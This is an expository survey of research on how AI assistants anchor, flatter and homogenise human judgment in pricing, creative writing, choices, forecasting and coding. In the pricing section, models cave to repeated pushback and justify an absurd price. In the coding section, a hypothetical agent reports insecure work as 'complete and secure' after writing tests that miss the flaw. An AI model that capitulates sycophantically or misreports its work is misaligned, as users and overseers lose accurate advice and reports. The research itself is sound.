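A first suggestion can also be a list or a draft. In *The LLM Effect*, Choi, Akter and colleagues (2024) asked four policy experts to analyse long interviews about AI policy in India. The experts first identified the topics the interviews covered. Two of them received a list of 22 topics from a version of GPT-4, and the other two worked without it.

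The two experts without the model's list found 14 and 21 topics, which they combined into a list of 27. The two with it found 14 and 12 and ended with a combined list of 12. They mostly grouped or deleted the model's suggestions and seldom added their own, much as programmers can fixate on the first code solution they see. All four experts then agreed on a final list of 20 topics, five of which the model had missed entirely. One of the five was policing and surveillance, which the experts insisted on keeping even though it took up only about 6% of the first set of interviews.

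In the second stage, each expert assigned the 20 agreed topics to the paragraphs of one interview with the model's suggestions and another without them. Choi and colleagues measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance matches. The experts' agreement with the model averaged 43.9% without suggestions and 71.5% with them. The experts also worked faster with suggestions, at 225 words a minute instead of 96.

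Choi and colleagues conclude that the experts were anchored. The suggestions changed the experts' labels, but the study can't show whether the labels got worse. An expert may see a label she hadn't thought of and correctly decide that it fits. To distinguish this from anchoring, the researchers would have needed an independent standard for the right labels, or deliberately irrelevant suggestions to see whether the experts kept those too. The shorter lists in the first stage are more worrying, because experts can't consider a topic that nobody mentions. However, that comparison rests on two people in each group.

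### When an assistant weakens an anchor

An assistant can also counter an anchor that came from elsewhere. In August 2025 the Behavioural Insights Team (BIT), a research and consulting organisation, tested this with 3,793 adults in the UK and the US. BIT's *How does LLM use affect decision-making?* (2025) describes four groups: the first had no assistant, the second could click to consult the assistant, the third had to send it at least one message before answering, and the fourth had to use a version that asked reflective questions and withheld answers. The assistant ran on Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash.

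In the anchoring test, participants first said whether the number of babies born in the US each day was above or below either 100 or 50,000. The question stated that this comparison number was random. They then estimated the true figure, which is about 9,900. Without an assistant, the median estimate was about 24,000 higher among people who had seen 50,000 than among those who had seen 100, an anchoring index of about 0.48, which is typical of human experiments. Among people who had to consult the ordinary assistant, the difference was about 2,000.

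The assistant probably achieved this by supplying the answer, which is easy to look up. Optional access reduced the effect by about 14,000, while the reflective version reduced it by about 4,000, which could be due to chance. The trial suggests that a well-informed number can displace a random one, which is useful only when the assistant's number is good. It gives little reason to think that the assistant taught people to resist anchors.

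Results for the other three biases were mixed:

| Bias | What BIT measured | No assistant | Had to use the ordinary assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sunk costs | Extra people keeping an inferior meeting room after paying $300 rather than $30 | 29 points | 16 points |
| Outcome bias | Extra people switching to a less reliable taxi route after one bad journey | 32 points | 10 points |
| Decoy effect | Fall in choices of the cheap magazine subscription after a poor-value option was added | 10 points | 30 points |

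The decoy was a print-only subscription that cost the same as print and online access together. The assistant often recognised the decoy, explained that it pushed people towards the combined subscription, and then recommended that subscription as the logical choice.

Dropout may have seriously distorted these figures. 94% of people without an assistant finished the survey, but only 70% of those who had to use the ordinary one did, and the people who left differed from those who stayed. BIT calculated that, under worst-case assumptions about the dropouts, some of the effects could shrink substantially or reverse. Any benefit may also last only while people have the assistant. When BIT gave participants new sunk-cost and decoy questions without it, it found no significant differences between the groups.

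### When the user supplies the first number

Numbers in a user's message can also anchor assistants. Huang and colleagues asked 11 models whether a quantity, such as the number of fjords in Norway, was higher or lower than a given figure, and then asked for the quantity itself. They also tried irrelevant numbers, such as a slot machine result before a question about a pelican's weight. They found clear anchoring on 22% to 61% of questions, depending on the model. Models that reason at length before answering did best, and irrelevant numbers generally had less effect than numbers in the question itself.

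Knowledge seems to protect models from anchoring, as it protected BIT's participants. *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal* (2026) reports a median anchoring index of exactly 0 when an OpenAI model, gpt-oss-120B, answered general-knowledge questions. For invented quantities, the index was 0.90 to 1.01, so the model's answers were close to the number it had seen. This may be reasonable, because the number in the question is the only clue to an invented quantity.

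*Confirmation Bias in LLM Pricing Recommendations* (Cohen and Hage-Youssef, July 2026) reports on more than 350,000 price recommendations for a premium T-shirt from two models, Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.4 Mini. The models received a detailed brief with costs, target margins and competitors' prices. Without a suggested price, Claude recommended $63.71 on average and GPT $56.97. In other runs, the message included a suggested price and attributed it to one of seven sources, such as an intern, a manager or the consulting firm McKinsey.

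Dividing each average shift by the distance between the model's usual price and the suggestion gives the model's own weight on advice:

| Suggested price | Claude Haiku 4.5 | GPT-5.4 Mini |
|---|---|---|
| Below the $12 unit cost | 0.02 (at $10) | 0.11 (at $10) |
| About 20% below the model's usual price | 0.46 (at $52) | 0.45 (at $47) |
| About 20% above | 0.45 (at $78) | 0.88 (at $70) |
| About 55% above | 0.15 (at $100) | 0.54 (at $90) |
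| Far too high for the product | 0.05 (at $160) | 0.12 (at $160) |
| Absurd | under 0.01 (at $1,000) | under 0.01 (at $1,000) |

Both models adjusted their prices in response to plausible suggestions and largely ignored silly ones, as a good adviser would. Claude also adjusted more when the source was more credible. A suggestion of $78 raised Claude's price by $8.46 when it came from McKinsey and by $5.17 when it came from an intern. GPT's price rose by about $11 at the equivalent level regardless of the source, which is harder to justify as weighing evidence. The clearest sign of anchoring was GPT's response to a suggestion of $1,000, which still raised its average price by $5.55 despite giving no information about a T-shirt's value.

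### A guess that returns as advice

If a manager mentions her own price before asking an AI assistant to recommend one, the recommendation may partly reflect her guess. Cohen and Hage-Youssef warn that she can mistake it for independent validation, because it comes with a confident justification based on costs and competitors.

The lamp maker's own estimate is £100, and the assistant would recommend £140 if she kept hers to herself. Giving the assistant's estimate the best weight, 0.8, she would settle on £132. But if she mentions her £100 and the assistant moves 45% of the way towards it, as Claude did for nearby suggestions, it recommends £122. She thinks this is an independent estimate, so she again moves 80% of the way towards it and settles on £117.60. Her guess has counted twice, which raises its total weight from 0.2 to 0.56 (0.2 + 0.8 × 0.45).

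With the error sizes used earlier, this raises the standard deviation of her final error from £8.94 to about £12, which is higher than if she had copied the assistant's unprompted answer. She is also likely to feel more confident, since the two estimates now seem £22 apart instead of £40. She can't tell from the reply alone whether the assistant treated her price as evidence, was anchored by it or was trying to please her.

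Questioning the answer can make the problem worse. In another part of the experiment, the models first recommended a price without seeing any suggestion. The researchers then asked, "Are you sure that this is the right selling price?" and added that one of the sources had suggested a different price. If the model didn't adopt that price, they repeated the challenge up to four more times, with growing insistence. The table shows how often the models adopted the exact price suggested.

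| Suggested price | Model | Suggestion given at the start | After one challenge | After up to five challenges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| About 20% above usual | Claude | 14.8% | 97.5% | 100% |
| | GPT | 7.0% | 32.1% | 68.1% |
| About 55% above usual | Claude | 0.1% | 63.6% | 99.3% |
| | GPT | 0.7% | 0.8% | 10.7% |
| $160 | Claude | 0% | 12.6% | 83.4% |
| | GPT | 0% | 0% | 0% |

In one conversation, Claude recommended $48 as a competitive launch price for a T-shirt. When told that an intern had suggested $160, it changed its answer to $160, reclassified the T-shirt as a luxury item and praised the 92.5% profit margin. A manager who saw only the second answer would have read a coherent argument for more than three times the original price.

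The experiment can't isolate the effect of "Are you sure?" because every challenge also repeated the suggested price and its source. The challenges were also more forceful than the opening suggestions, which only asked the model to note a price, so pressure may explain much of what looks like an effect of timing. Counting only exact matches also exaggerates the contrast for GPT. When the suggestion of $70 came at the start, 85% of GPT's recommendations were within $2 of it, though few matched it exactly.

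The results may not apply to other assistants. Claude Haiku and GPT Mini are among the smaller models their makers offer, and they differed greatly from each other under pressure. Cohen and Hage-Youssef also tested Google's Gemini 3 Flash, which showed little or no consistent response to suggested prices, but they left it out of the main analysis because its answers were unreliable.

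## Why users of the same assistant end up with similar work

Training makes assistants favour familiar answers, so many users who ask similar questions get much the same first suggestion, which may anchor them all. But people also edit, combine and reject suggestions, so their work may still differ. To find out whether it becomes more similar, researchers compare texts people wrote with an assistant to texts people wrote without one.

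### Measuring how alike texts are

As in the Artificial Hivemind study, researchers usually begin by converting each text into a list of numbers, called an embedding. They treat each list as an arrow and measure the angle between two arrows. The cosine of that angle is the cosine similarity of the two texts:

$$\text{similarity}(a,b) = \frac{a \cdot b}{|a|\,|b|}$$

Real embeddings contain hundreds of numbers, but two are enough to show the arithmetic. Suppose three lamp descriptions have the embeddings (3, 4), (4, 3) and (4, −3), each of length 5. The first two have a similarity of (3×4 + 4×3)/25 = 0.96, so they are nearly the same. The first and third have a similarity of (3×4 − 4×3)/25 = 0, so they have little in common. The second and third have a similarity of 0.28, and the average of the three pairs is 0.41.

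An assistant has made texts more alike if the average similarity between pairs of texts is higher among people who used it than among comparable people who didn't. Some researchers report distance, which is 1 minus the similarity. Others compare each text with the centroid, the average of all the other texts. In a large set, similarity to the centroid is roughly the square root of the average similarity between pairs, so a pairwise average of 0.16 corresponds to a centroid similarity of about 0.4. Scores also depend on the embedding model and on how narrow the topic is. A single score therefore means little unless it is compared with the score of another group that had the same task and was assessed with the same measure.

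Embeddings also blend surface similarity (in wording, names or syntax) with similarity of approach (in the underlying idea, method or strategy). Two sellers might both write "timeless elegance" about very different lamps, or describe the same mushroom lamp in different words.

### Better stories that are more alike

Doshi and Hauser (2024) ran the founding experiment, reported in *Generative AI enhances individual creativity but reduces the collective diversity*. They asked 293 people in the UK to write an eight-sentence story about an adventure at sea, in the jungle or on another planet. One group worked alone. A second could request one three-sentence story idea from GPT-4, and a third could request up to five. Of those who had the option, 88% requested at least one idea. Participants could not copy and paste the ideas.

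Another 600 people then each rated six stories without knowing that some writers had used AI. Usefulness meant that a story suited its readers and could be developed into a publishable book.

| Change compared with writing alone | One idea available | Up to five ideas available |
|---|---|---|
| Novelty rating | +5.4% | +8.1% |
| Usefulness rating | +3.7% | +9.0% |
| Similarity to the group's other stories (0–100 scale) | +0.87 | +0.72 |

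The writers who scored lowest on a creativity word test beforehand gained most. With up to five ideas, their novelty ratings rose by 10.7%, to the level of the most creative writers, whose ratings hardly changed.

The rise of 0.87 points on a 100-point scale is about a tenth of the range of scores among people who wrote alone, which was only 8.1 points. Stories by writers with access to AI were also about 5% closer to the AI's ideas, which suggests that those ideas anchored the writers. Having five ideas to choose from instead of one barely reduced the effect.

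Doshi and Hauser compare this to a social dilemma. Each writer does better by using the AI, but if everyone uses it, readers get a narrower range of stories. Writers could not see this narrowing in the ratings, because each reader saw only two stories on each topic and had little chance to notice recurring plots.

The study's design may have exaggerated the effect, because every click sent GPT-4 the same short request for a story summary on the topic. People who write their own requests might get more varied ideas. The design may also have understated the effect, because the writers couldn't paste in AI text or ask for a full draft, as ordinary users can.

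### The size of the average effect

De Rooij and Biskjaer (2026), in *Does generative AI make us think alike?*, combined 61 results from 19 studies comparing people using generative AI with people working alone. A shorter version of the analysis, *Generative AI Makes Creative Output More Homogeneous* (2026), reports an average effect of d = 0.334, meaning that AI use raised similarity by about a third of a standard deviation.

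If the scores follow a bell curve, the average AI-assisted text is more similar to the others in its group than 63% of unassisted texts are to the others in theirs. In a random pair with one text from each group, the AI-assisted text will be more similar to its group about 59% of the time, compared with 50% if AI had no effect. Most of the variety therefore remains, and nobody could detect the effect by reading a single essay.

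De Rooij and Biskjaer argue that even a subtle effect can matter when many people use similar systems. The average effect stays the same size as more people use them, but it moves them all in a similar direction. A teacher with strong habits makes her thirty pupils more alike, but the teacher next door influences her own class differently. A few popular assistants could influence both classes in the same way. The argument is reasonable, but experiments with a few hundred people can't test it.

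*Real-world evidence shows generative AI is making human creative output more uniform* (Dolan, 2026) reports that the effect was strongest when people had to solve a defined problem, such as improving public transport, and weaker in open-ended exercises, such as listing uses for a paperclip. People with a specific problem may rely more on the first workable suggestion. Some studies found that people's ideas remained more alike after they stopped using AI, and others found less variety in published essays and artworks, but both findings rest on few studies.

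### When AI ideas add variety

A large experiment found instead that AI examples can make a group's ideas more varied. Ashkinaze, Mendelsohn and colleagues (2025), in *How AI Ideas Affect the Creativity, Diversity, and Evolution of Human Ideas*, asked 844 volunteers for creative uses for everyday objects such as a tyre or a shoe, and collected 3,414 ideas. Participants saw a set of examples before answering. The control group saw the six most recent ideas from earlier participants. In other groups, a few or many of the examples came from ChatGPT.

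Ideas were more varied among people who saw many AI examples than in the control group. The difference was 0.31 when the researchers labelled the AI examples and 0.26 when they didn't, on a scale where 0 means no difference and 1 means that every value in one group exceeds every value in the other. Seeing only a few AI examples had little or no effect on variety. The ideas were no more creative in any group when scored by a model trained on human ratings.

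Different control groups explain much of the conflict between Doshi and Hauser's results and those of Ashkinaze and colleagues. Doshi and Hauser's control writers worked alone, while Ashkinaze and colleagues' control participants saw one another's ideas, which grew more alike as each chain of 20 participants went on. This narrowing did not occur when participants also saw many AI examples. An assistant can therefore reduce variety among people who would otherwise think independently, and increase it in a group whose members already copy one another.

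The two experiments also differ in how people came across the AI's ideas. Participants in Ashkinaze and colleagues' experiment had not asked for help and saw the ideas in a list, as they might on social media. People who request an idea for their own task probably have more reason to use it.

### More varied words, fewer distinct ideas

Moon, Kushlev and colleagues, in *The Creative Link Between Words and Ideas is Weakening*, compared college application essays written by 372,793 applicants before and after ChatGPT's release in 2022. The later essays used more varied words, but the sentences within each essay covered a narrower range of ideas, and the essays differed less from one another in theme.

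Raters thought the later essays were more creative, even when they considered many essays together, because the richer vocabulary outweighed the sameness of the ideas. An admissions officer who relied on her impression of originality could therefore miss how similar the ideas had become.

Comparing years isn't enough to establish that ChatGPT was responsible, because other things changed too. In June 2023, for example, the US Supreme Court ended race-conscious admissions, which gave some applicants a new reason to write about their backgrounds. This may have contributed to the trends, which were strongest among applicants from minorities. Moon and colleagues also ran three controlled experiments, in which using AI produced the same combination of varied words and similar ideas. The experiments make AI a likely cause, but the essays aren't enough to determine how much of the change it accounts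 for.

Sourati, Karimi-Malekabadi and colleagues (2025), in *The Shrinking Landscape of Linguistic Diversity*, seem to have found the reverse. Across more than 880,000 texts, they report that LLMs polishing people's writing kept the core content but cut the variation in the writing's complexity by 21 to 50%. The two findings about language are compatible, because an assistant can widen the vocabulary of every essay and thereby make all the essays equally wordy. The findings about content probably differ because a writer who asks for polish has already supplied the content, while an applicant may ask ChatGPT what to write about.

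Polishing text with an LLM may also make users' work more similar. For *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2026) had LLMs revise essays from 2021. The revisions shifted the essays' embeddings a long way and mostly in the same direction, even when the researchers asked only for grammar corrections, whereas human revisions of the same essays had made small shifts in various directions. Embeddings respond to style as well as meaning, so some of this shift may be stylistic. But LLM use also changed what essays argued. In a separate experiment, extensive use led to nearly 70% more essays that took no side on the question.

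Shared wording can also spread into speech. Yakura, Lopez-Lopez and colleagues (2024), in *Empirical Evidence of Large Language Model's Influence on Human Spoken Communication*, found that words ChatGPT uses unusually often, such as "delve" and "meticulous", abruptly became more common in unscripted podcasts after its release. In an experiment with 496 people, participants picked up a chatbot's words after one brief conversation. People who share this vocabulary may still hold different opinions.

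### Who supplies the idea

An experiment can test whether asking for ideas and asking for polish have different effects. In *Human diversity fuels collective creativity that large language models cannot simulate*, Dong and Yakura (2026) asked 644 people, about half of them native English speakers, to complete sentences such as "It feels like ___. This is because ___" about experiences like a boring class or a messy room. One group had no AI. A second received five complete suggestions from GPT-4o before writing. A third wrote their own metaphor first, then received five suggested explanations for it.

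The table shows how similar the metaphors in each group were to their centroid, so higher numbers mean less variety.

| Condition | Native English speakers | Other speakers |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 0.421 | 0.398 |
| AI suggested metaphors | 0.457 | 0.451 |
| AI explained the writer's own metaphor | 0.426 | 0.409 |

Dong and Yakura found that metaphors became more alike when the AI suggested them, but their similarity hardly changed when people wrote their own and the AI suggested only the explanations. The second result is close to guaranteed, because people wrote each metaphor before the AI offered anything. The explanations are a better test of what happens when AI refines people's ideas. When Dong and Yakura measured metaphors and explanations together, the group with suggested explanations was also more uniform than the group without AI. So people who answer first keep their ideas, but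 the text they then let the assistant write still tends to resemble other users' text.

Without AI, non-native speakers produced a more varied set of metaphors than native speakers, perhaps because they could draw on images from another language. This difference was no longer detectable when the AI suggested the metaphors. An assistant may therefore reduce variety most in groups whose members have the most different backgrounds, although the data aren't enough to confirm that non-native speakers lost more variety than native speakers.

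As in the story experiment, writers had a reason to accept the AI's ideas. Independent raters found the AI-assisted group's metaphors more apt and better explained. Novelty improved most among the weakest metaphors, and the best ones by non-native speakers did not improve.

### From texts to choices

Matz, Klugescheid and colleagues (2025), in *The Basic B**** Effect*, tested what would happen if an assistant chose what people watch, read and buy. They took the Facebook pages that 1,000 Americans followed and had GPT-4o repeatedly choose between two pages from the same person's list. They compared its choices with random picks, which stood in for the person's own taste. GPT-4o leaned towards the more popular page, which made its selections 0.21 standard deviations less distinctive than the random ones. When it had a profile of the person, the difference was only 0.08.

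In a second study, 348 people each picked 10 to 15 films, books or podcasts from a catalogue of 150, and two versions of GPT-5 mini picked the same number for them. The generic version received no information about the person, while the personalised version received a summary of their ChatGPT history. The table compares both versions' picks with people's own, in standard deviations.

| | Distinctiveness (choosing less popular items) | Variety of content within one person's list |
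|---|---|---|
| Generic assistant | −2.20 | +0.29 |
| Personalised assistant | +0.74 | −0.18 |

The generic assistant steered everyone strongly towards the most popular items. The personalised one chose less popular items than people chose for themselves, but it gave each person a slightly narrower list. Matz told CBS News, in *AI could make people dull, one scientist fears. Here's why*, that an LLM predicts the most likely next word and "by definition, that's average". This fits the generic assistant well, but not the personalised one in the second study.

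In both studies the assistant chose in place of people, so the results show what would happen if users accepted every pick. The second study also had some participants choose for themselves from a catalogue that ChatGPT had sorted, either generically or to suit them. The sorting made almost no difference to what they chose. The pull towards popular options may therefore be strong only when people let the assistant decide.

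### Forty analyses of one question

Data analysis requires many small choices, such as which countries to include and which statistical model to fit. In an earlier study, 73 teams of researchers used the same data to test whether immigration reduces public support for social policy, and reached very different answers. In *AI Coding Agents in Social Science*, Alizadeh, Gilardi and colleagues (2026) gave the same task to two coding agents, which are assistants that write and run code on their own. Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex each did it 20 times from an identical request.

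Codex and Claude Code did not settle on one standard analysis. Codex's methods varied about as much as the human teams' did. Claude Code tried 53 statistical models per run on average, compared with 18 for Codex and 16 for a sample of 20 human teams. Both agents' estimates were mostly close to the human ones.

This is good evidence that one assistant can take many approaches to the same problem, at least when it has to make dozens of decisions. Someone who asks for one metaphor gets only the most favoured answer, whereas small differences can add up over a long analysis. But some of the variety was within single runs, which doesn't make one user's analysis different from another's. Codex used the same standard type of regression in 95% of its runs. No users took part, so the study can't show how researchers would change the analyses they received.

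The prompt affected the conclusions more than the methods. When Alizadeh and colleagues told Claude Code to look for results that supported the hypothesis, the share of runs in which it declared the hypothesis supported rose from 10% to 90%, although the estimates hardly changed. Two users hoping for opposite results could therefore get opposite conclusions from nearly the same estimates.

### How a group can get worse as its members improve

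Less variety is an obvious loss in stories, where readers want something new. It can also harm groups that only want the right answer. Suppose a lamp's market value is £100 and a shop sets its price by averaging two employees' estimates. One says £80 and the other £130, so the average is £105. Both then consult the same assistant and revise their estimates to £115 and £117. Each estimate is now closer to the market value, but the average is £116, which is off by £16 instead of £5.

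An exact identity explains this. For any set of estimates x with average x̄ and true value T:

$$(\bar{x} - T)^2 = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i (x_i - T)^2 - \frac{1}{n}\sum_i (x_i - \bar{x})^2$$

The squared error of the group's average estimate equals the average squared error of its members minus the diversity of their estimates, measured as the average squared distance from the group's average. Each person's error is the difference between her estimate and the group's average plus the difference between that average and the truth. Squaring this sum and averaging across the group gives the result, because differences from an average add up to zero, so the cross terms disappear.

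| | Estimates | Average individual error | Diversity | Group error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without the assistant | £80 and £130 | 650 | 625 | 25 |
| With the assistant | £115 and £117 | 257 | 1 | 256 |

The assistant cut the average individual error by 393 but diversity by 624. The employees' original mistakes had nearly cancelled out because one was too low and the other too high, but their new mistakes were in the same direction.

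Under the identity, more diversity does not reduce the group error if the average individual error rises by the same amount. If the employees had said £60 and £150, diversity would have risen to 2,025, but the average individual error would have risen to 2,050 and the group error would still be 25. For this reason, *Wisdom of LLM Crowds* (2026) defines useful diversity as weakly correlated errors rather than mere spread.

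Experiments with groups of LLMs support this. In *The Wisdom of Artificial Deliberative Crowds*, Barrera-Lemarchand, Sigman and Navajas (2026) had models discuss questions in small groups, then averaged the groups' answers. Discussion improved the answers when the models came from different families, but not when they were copies of one model. Mixing people and models can also help. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) describes work by Abels and Lenaerts in which mixed groups of 2 to 16 beat both all-human and all-LLM groups. The mixed groups combined models that were individually more accurate with people who were more varied.

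### When everyone makes the same mistake

Shared mistakes can do harm even if nobody averages anything. Suppose ten employers consider the same strong applicant. If each employer's staff would independently make the mistake of rejecting her 40% of the time, the chance that all ten reject her is about 1 in 10,000. If all ten instead use the same screening tool, which wrongly rejects such applicants only 30% of the time, each employer makes fewer mistakes, but the chance that all ten reject her rises to 30%.

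Researchers call this reliance on one system algorithmic monoculture, and Jon Kleinberg and Manish Raghavan developed a formal theory of it in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (2021). *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026) summarises their result as showing that a shared scoring rule can look best to each decision-maker and still leave society worse off than noisier, independent judgements would. However, *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) puts a limit on the loss in one model of a hiring market and concludes that monoculture does not seem to pose a grave risk there.

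Using different assistants helps only if they make different mistakes. Suppose each adviser's estimates typically miss by σ, and the errors of any two advisers have a correlation of ρ. The average of n estimates then typically misses by:

$$\sigma\sqrt{\rho + \frac{1-\rho}{n}}$$

With σ at £20, the difference is large:

| Number of advisers | Independent errors | Errors with a correlation of 0.78 |
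|---|---|---|
| 1 | £20.00 | £20.00 |
| 3 | £11.55 | £18.48 |
| 100 | £2.00 | £17.69 |

*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 yes-or-no forecasting questions. The figure of 0.78 is the middle of that range. If the same held for lamp prices, a seller who consulted all three models would gain little over asking one.

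But that range probably overstates how many mistakes the models share. If two forecasters both give a fair coin a 50% chance of landing heads, they will be off by the same amount in the same direction whichever way it lands. Their errors have a correlation of 1, although neither has made a mistake. Any two sensible forecasters will share some error of this kind. Some models' training data may also have included the answers to certain questions, which would make the models look alike.

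*The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) makes a similar point about tests with right answers. Suppose two models are each right 80% of the time. If their mistakes were independent, they would both be right or both be wrong on 68% of questions (0.8² + 0.2²). But if 60% of the questions are so easy that both models always get them right, and each has an independent 50% chance on the rest, they would agree in this way on 80% of questions without any shared flaw. Whether two models agree too much therefore depends on what the researcher assumes about the questions. Schaeffer and colleagues raised a similar objection to the Artificial Hivemind study's baseline.

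### When sameness helps

If everyone copies the assistant, diversity falls to zero and the group's error is simply the assistant's error. In the shop example, the employees' average was £5 out, while their typical individual error was about £25 (√650). The effect of copying then depends on how far out the assistant is:

| Assistant's error | Effect on typical individual error | Effect on the group's average |
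|---|---|---|
| Under £5 | improves | improves |
| £5 to £25 | improves | worsens |
| Over £25 | worsens | worsens |

The conflict occurs in the middle row, which covers a wider range when people's own mistakes cancel out well. This conflict matters only if someone combines the estimates. A lamp maker who sets her own price gets no benefit from a stranger's error in the other direction, so she is better off with a more accurate estimate.

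Convergence is desirable when the shared answer is right. In *More Isn't Always Better* (2026), people made predictions with advice from panels of AI systems. When all five systems on a panel agreed, they were highly accurate, and people benefited from following them. Advice from a panel that split almost evenly did not significantly improve people's predictions.

Sameness can also be useful in itself. Sourati, Ziabari and Dehghani (2026) mostly warn against it in *The homogenizing effect of large language models on human expression and thought*, but they accept that too much variety makes it harder for people to communicate and coordinate. For example, a shared invoice format saves everyone time, even if a better one exists.

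*AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* (2025) describes a study by Riedl and Bogert of 52,000 chess players who used AI to analyse their games. The feedback improved their play, but their opening moves became more alike. Much of this convergence was probably towards better moves, because chess programs are far stronger than people.

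## How developers judge an assistant's code

The first widely used AI coding tools suggested a line or two at a time, and developers still wrote most of the program. Chat assistants then began to supply whole functions for developers to read, edit and paste in. Coding agents now plan a change, edit the files, run the program and report back.

*Cognitive Biases in LLM-Assisted Software Development* (Zhou, Saghi et al., 2026) describes a shift in developers' work from producing solutions to evaluating them. A developer using an agent may evaluate only a summary of its work. Such use is now regular. Anthropic reports that Claude Code users spend an average of 20 hours a week with it.

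### One feature request

Suppose the lamp maker hires a developer to add a page to her online shop where customers can track their orders. He passes the request to a coding agent and can defer to it at four points:

1. The plan. The agent proposes a web address for each order, ending in the order number. He agrees, without noticing that the customer with order 1042 could type 1043 and see a stranger's name and address. The plan also settles things he never mentioned, such as which software library to use.
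2. The suggestion. The agent writes the code. He opens the page for a trial order, sees that it works and accepts the code unread.
3. The test result. The agent writes and runs tests to check that customers can see their own orders. They all pass, but none checks whether a stranger can see them too.
4. The final report. The agent reports that order tracking is complete and secure, and the lamp maker launches it.

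The passing tests are weak evidence, because the agent that overlooked the problem in the plan also chose what to test. The flaw was easiest to prevent at the start, when the developer only had to ask who should be able to open the page. By the end, to find it, he would have to doubt a plan he had approved, code that ran and tests that passed.

### Two thousand actions by fourteen developers

Zhou and colleagues watched seven students and seven professionals work on their own projects for an hour each. The developers used whichever assistant they liked and described their thinking aloud. The researchers divided the sessions into 2,013 actions, such as editing a file or writing a prompt, and 808 of these involved an LLM.

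To decide which actions were biased, the researchers started from a list of 239 known biases. With a cognitive psychologist, they selected 90 that could affect work with an LLM and sorted them into 15 categories, 13 of which appeared in the sessions. They also recorded reversals, meaning actions a developer later had to undo, redo or discard.

| | With an LLM | Without an LLM | All actions |
|---|---|---|---|
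| Number of actions | 808 | 1,205 | 2,013 |
| Coded as biased | 456 (56.4%) | 527 (43.7%) | 983 (48.8%) |
| Later reversed | 238 (29.5%) | 267 (22.2%) | 505 (25.1%) |

The researchers coded 56.4% of LLM actions as biased. The paper's abstract describes this figure as the share of biased actions that involved an LLM, but that share is 46.4% based on the counts (456 out of 983).

Three of the categories matter most here. One action could belong to several.

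| Category | What the developer does | Share of LLM actions | Reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instant gratification | Takes a quick result despite likely later costs | 19.3% | 29.5% |
| Suggester preference | Favours a suggestion because it comes from an automated system | 12.6% | 21.6% |
| Fixation | Sticks to an initial assumption despite new evidence | 9.4% | 43.4% |

Instant gratification led one developer to paste in styling code he wasn't sure would work. It broke his page, and he had to ask ChatGPT to restore it. In a case of fixation, another developer got an error from ChatGPT's code for reading a file. She blamed the programming environment and kept running copies of the same code before noticing that the file path was wrong. She came up with the mistaken explanation herself, so fixation in this study doesn't always mean anchoring on an assistant's suggestion.

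Some developers also trusted the assistant too little. One developer, after getting a faulty answer from ChatGPT, dismissed a later, correct answer because he thought ChatGPT was repeating itself.

The study's examples are more useful than its percentages. The significance tests treat the actions as independent, but they came from only 14 people, so one person's habit could count dozens of times. The observers also had to infer bias from what people did and said, knowing whether an LLM was involved, and they settled disagreements by discussion. They may have labelled some sensible behaviour as biased. For instance, running code can be an easier first check than reading it, and one developer who pasted in code without reading it and tried again whenever it failed had an error-free version after seven minutes.

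The bias label is also a weak guide to which actions went wrong. Developers reversed 29.8% of the biased LLM actions and, by subtraction, about 29% of the other LLM actions. Fixation was the clearest exception. However, counting only reversals made within an hour misses slower failures, and the developer who built the tracking page would have reversed nothing.

A comparison with an older study also gives little sign that LLMs make programming more biased overall. Chattopadhyay and colleagues observed developers working without LLMs in 2020 and coded 45.7% of their actions as biased. Zhou and colleagues used the same categories and got 47.1%. The earlier developers reversed 52.9% of their actions, about twice the share in the newer study, though the two studies involved different people doing different tasks.

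Zhou and colleagues also showed 22 other developers a scenario for each of the 15 categories. For 14 categories, at least half of these developers thought the behaviour harmed software development. This suggests that developers recognise the patterns, but not that they notice them in their own work.

### Whether assisted code is less secure

An early experiment by Perry and colleagues made security the best-known worry about assisted code. *The Effect of Security-Focused Prompts on Reported Findings* (2026) reports that participants who used an AI assistant for security-related tasks wrote less secure code than those without one, and were more likely to believe their code was secure. The paper also cites an audit by Pearce and colleagues, who found vulnerabilities in about 40% of 1,689 programs generated by GitHub Copilot. They designed their prompts around dangerous types of flaw, so the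 rate in ordinary work could be lower. Fu and colleagues looked at code that Copilot had written in public projects, and found weaknesses in 29.5% of the Python samples and 24.2% of the JavaScript ones. These percentages don't measure how often people make the same mistakes without help.

More recent experiments have not clearly reproduced the harm. *The Impact of AI-Assisted Development on Software Security* (2026) compared people using the free version of Google's Gemini, the paid version or no assistant, and found no significant differences in the security of their code. Participants with more programming experience wrote more secure code.

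In *Understanding the Impact of AI Code Assistants on Security API Usage* (2026), 44 professional developers did security tasks both with and without Copilot. Copilot helped them write working code, especially on harder tasks. Nobody produced a fully secure solution in either condition, so a count of fully secure solutions can't show whether Copilot made security better or worse. The developers knew that the researchers would assess security, but few considered it when using Copilot, and many did not realise that their finished code was insecure.

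On this evidence, an assistant often fails to supply a requirement the developer forgot, but it doesn't necessarily make a given piece of code less secure. Even at the same rate of error, there could be more flaws in total if developers produce more code. *From Preventive to Reactive* (2026), a qualitative study of professional engineers, found that those using assistants think about security less while writing code and more while reviewing it. A developer who writes the tracking page himself has to decide who can open it, but if he only reviews the page, he has to notice that this decision is missing.

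### When an AI tool has already reviewed the code

Most software teams have a second developer review a change before it goes live, and an AI tool can now review it first. In *Rethinking Code Review Workflows with LLM Assistance* (2025), developers at the Swedish company WirelessCar tried a tool that showed its review immediately and another that answered questions on demand. They generally preferred to see the AI's review first, but this depended on how well they knew the code and how serious the change was. The experiment measured what the developers liked, which may differ from what helps them find faults.

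*Same Scrutiny, More Time* (2026) used eye tracking while participants reviewed four short Python files with deliberately inserted faults. Some saw a label attributing a piece of code to an invented AI tool, while others saw the same code without the label. Reviewers spent more time on labelled code but did not scrutinise it differently. The label identified the code's supposed author, not whether the code was sound, so this result provides little evidence about how reviewers respond to an AI tool's approval.

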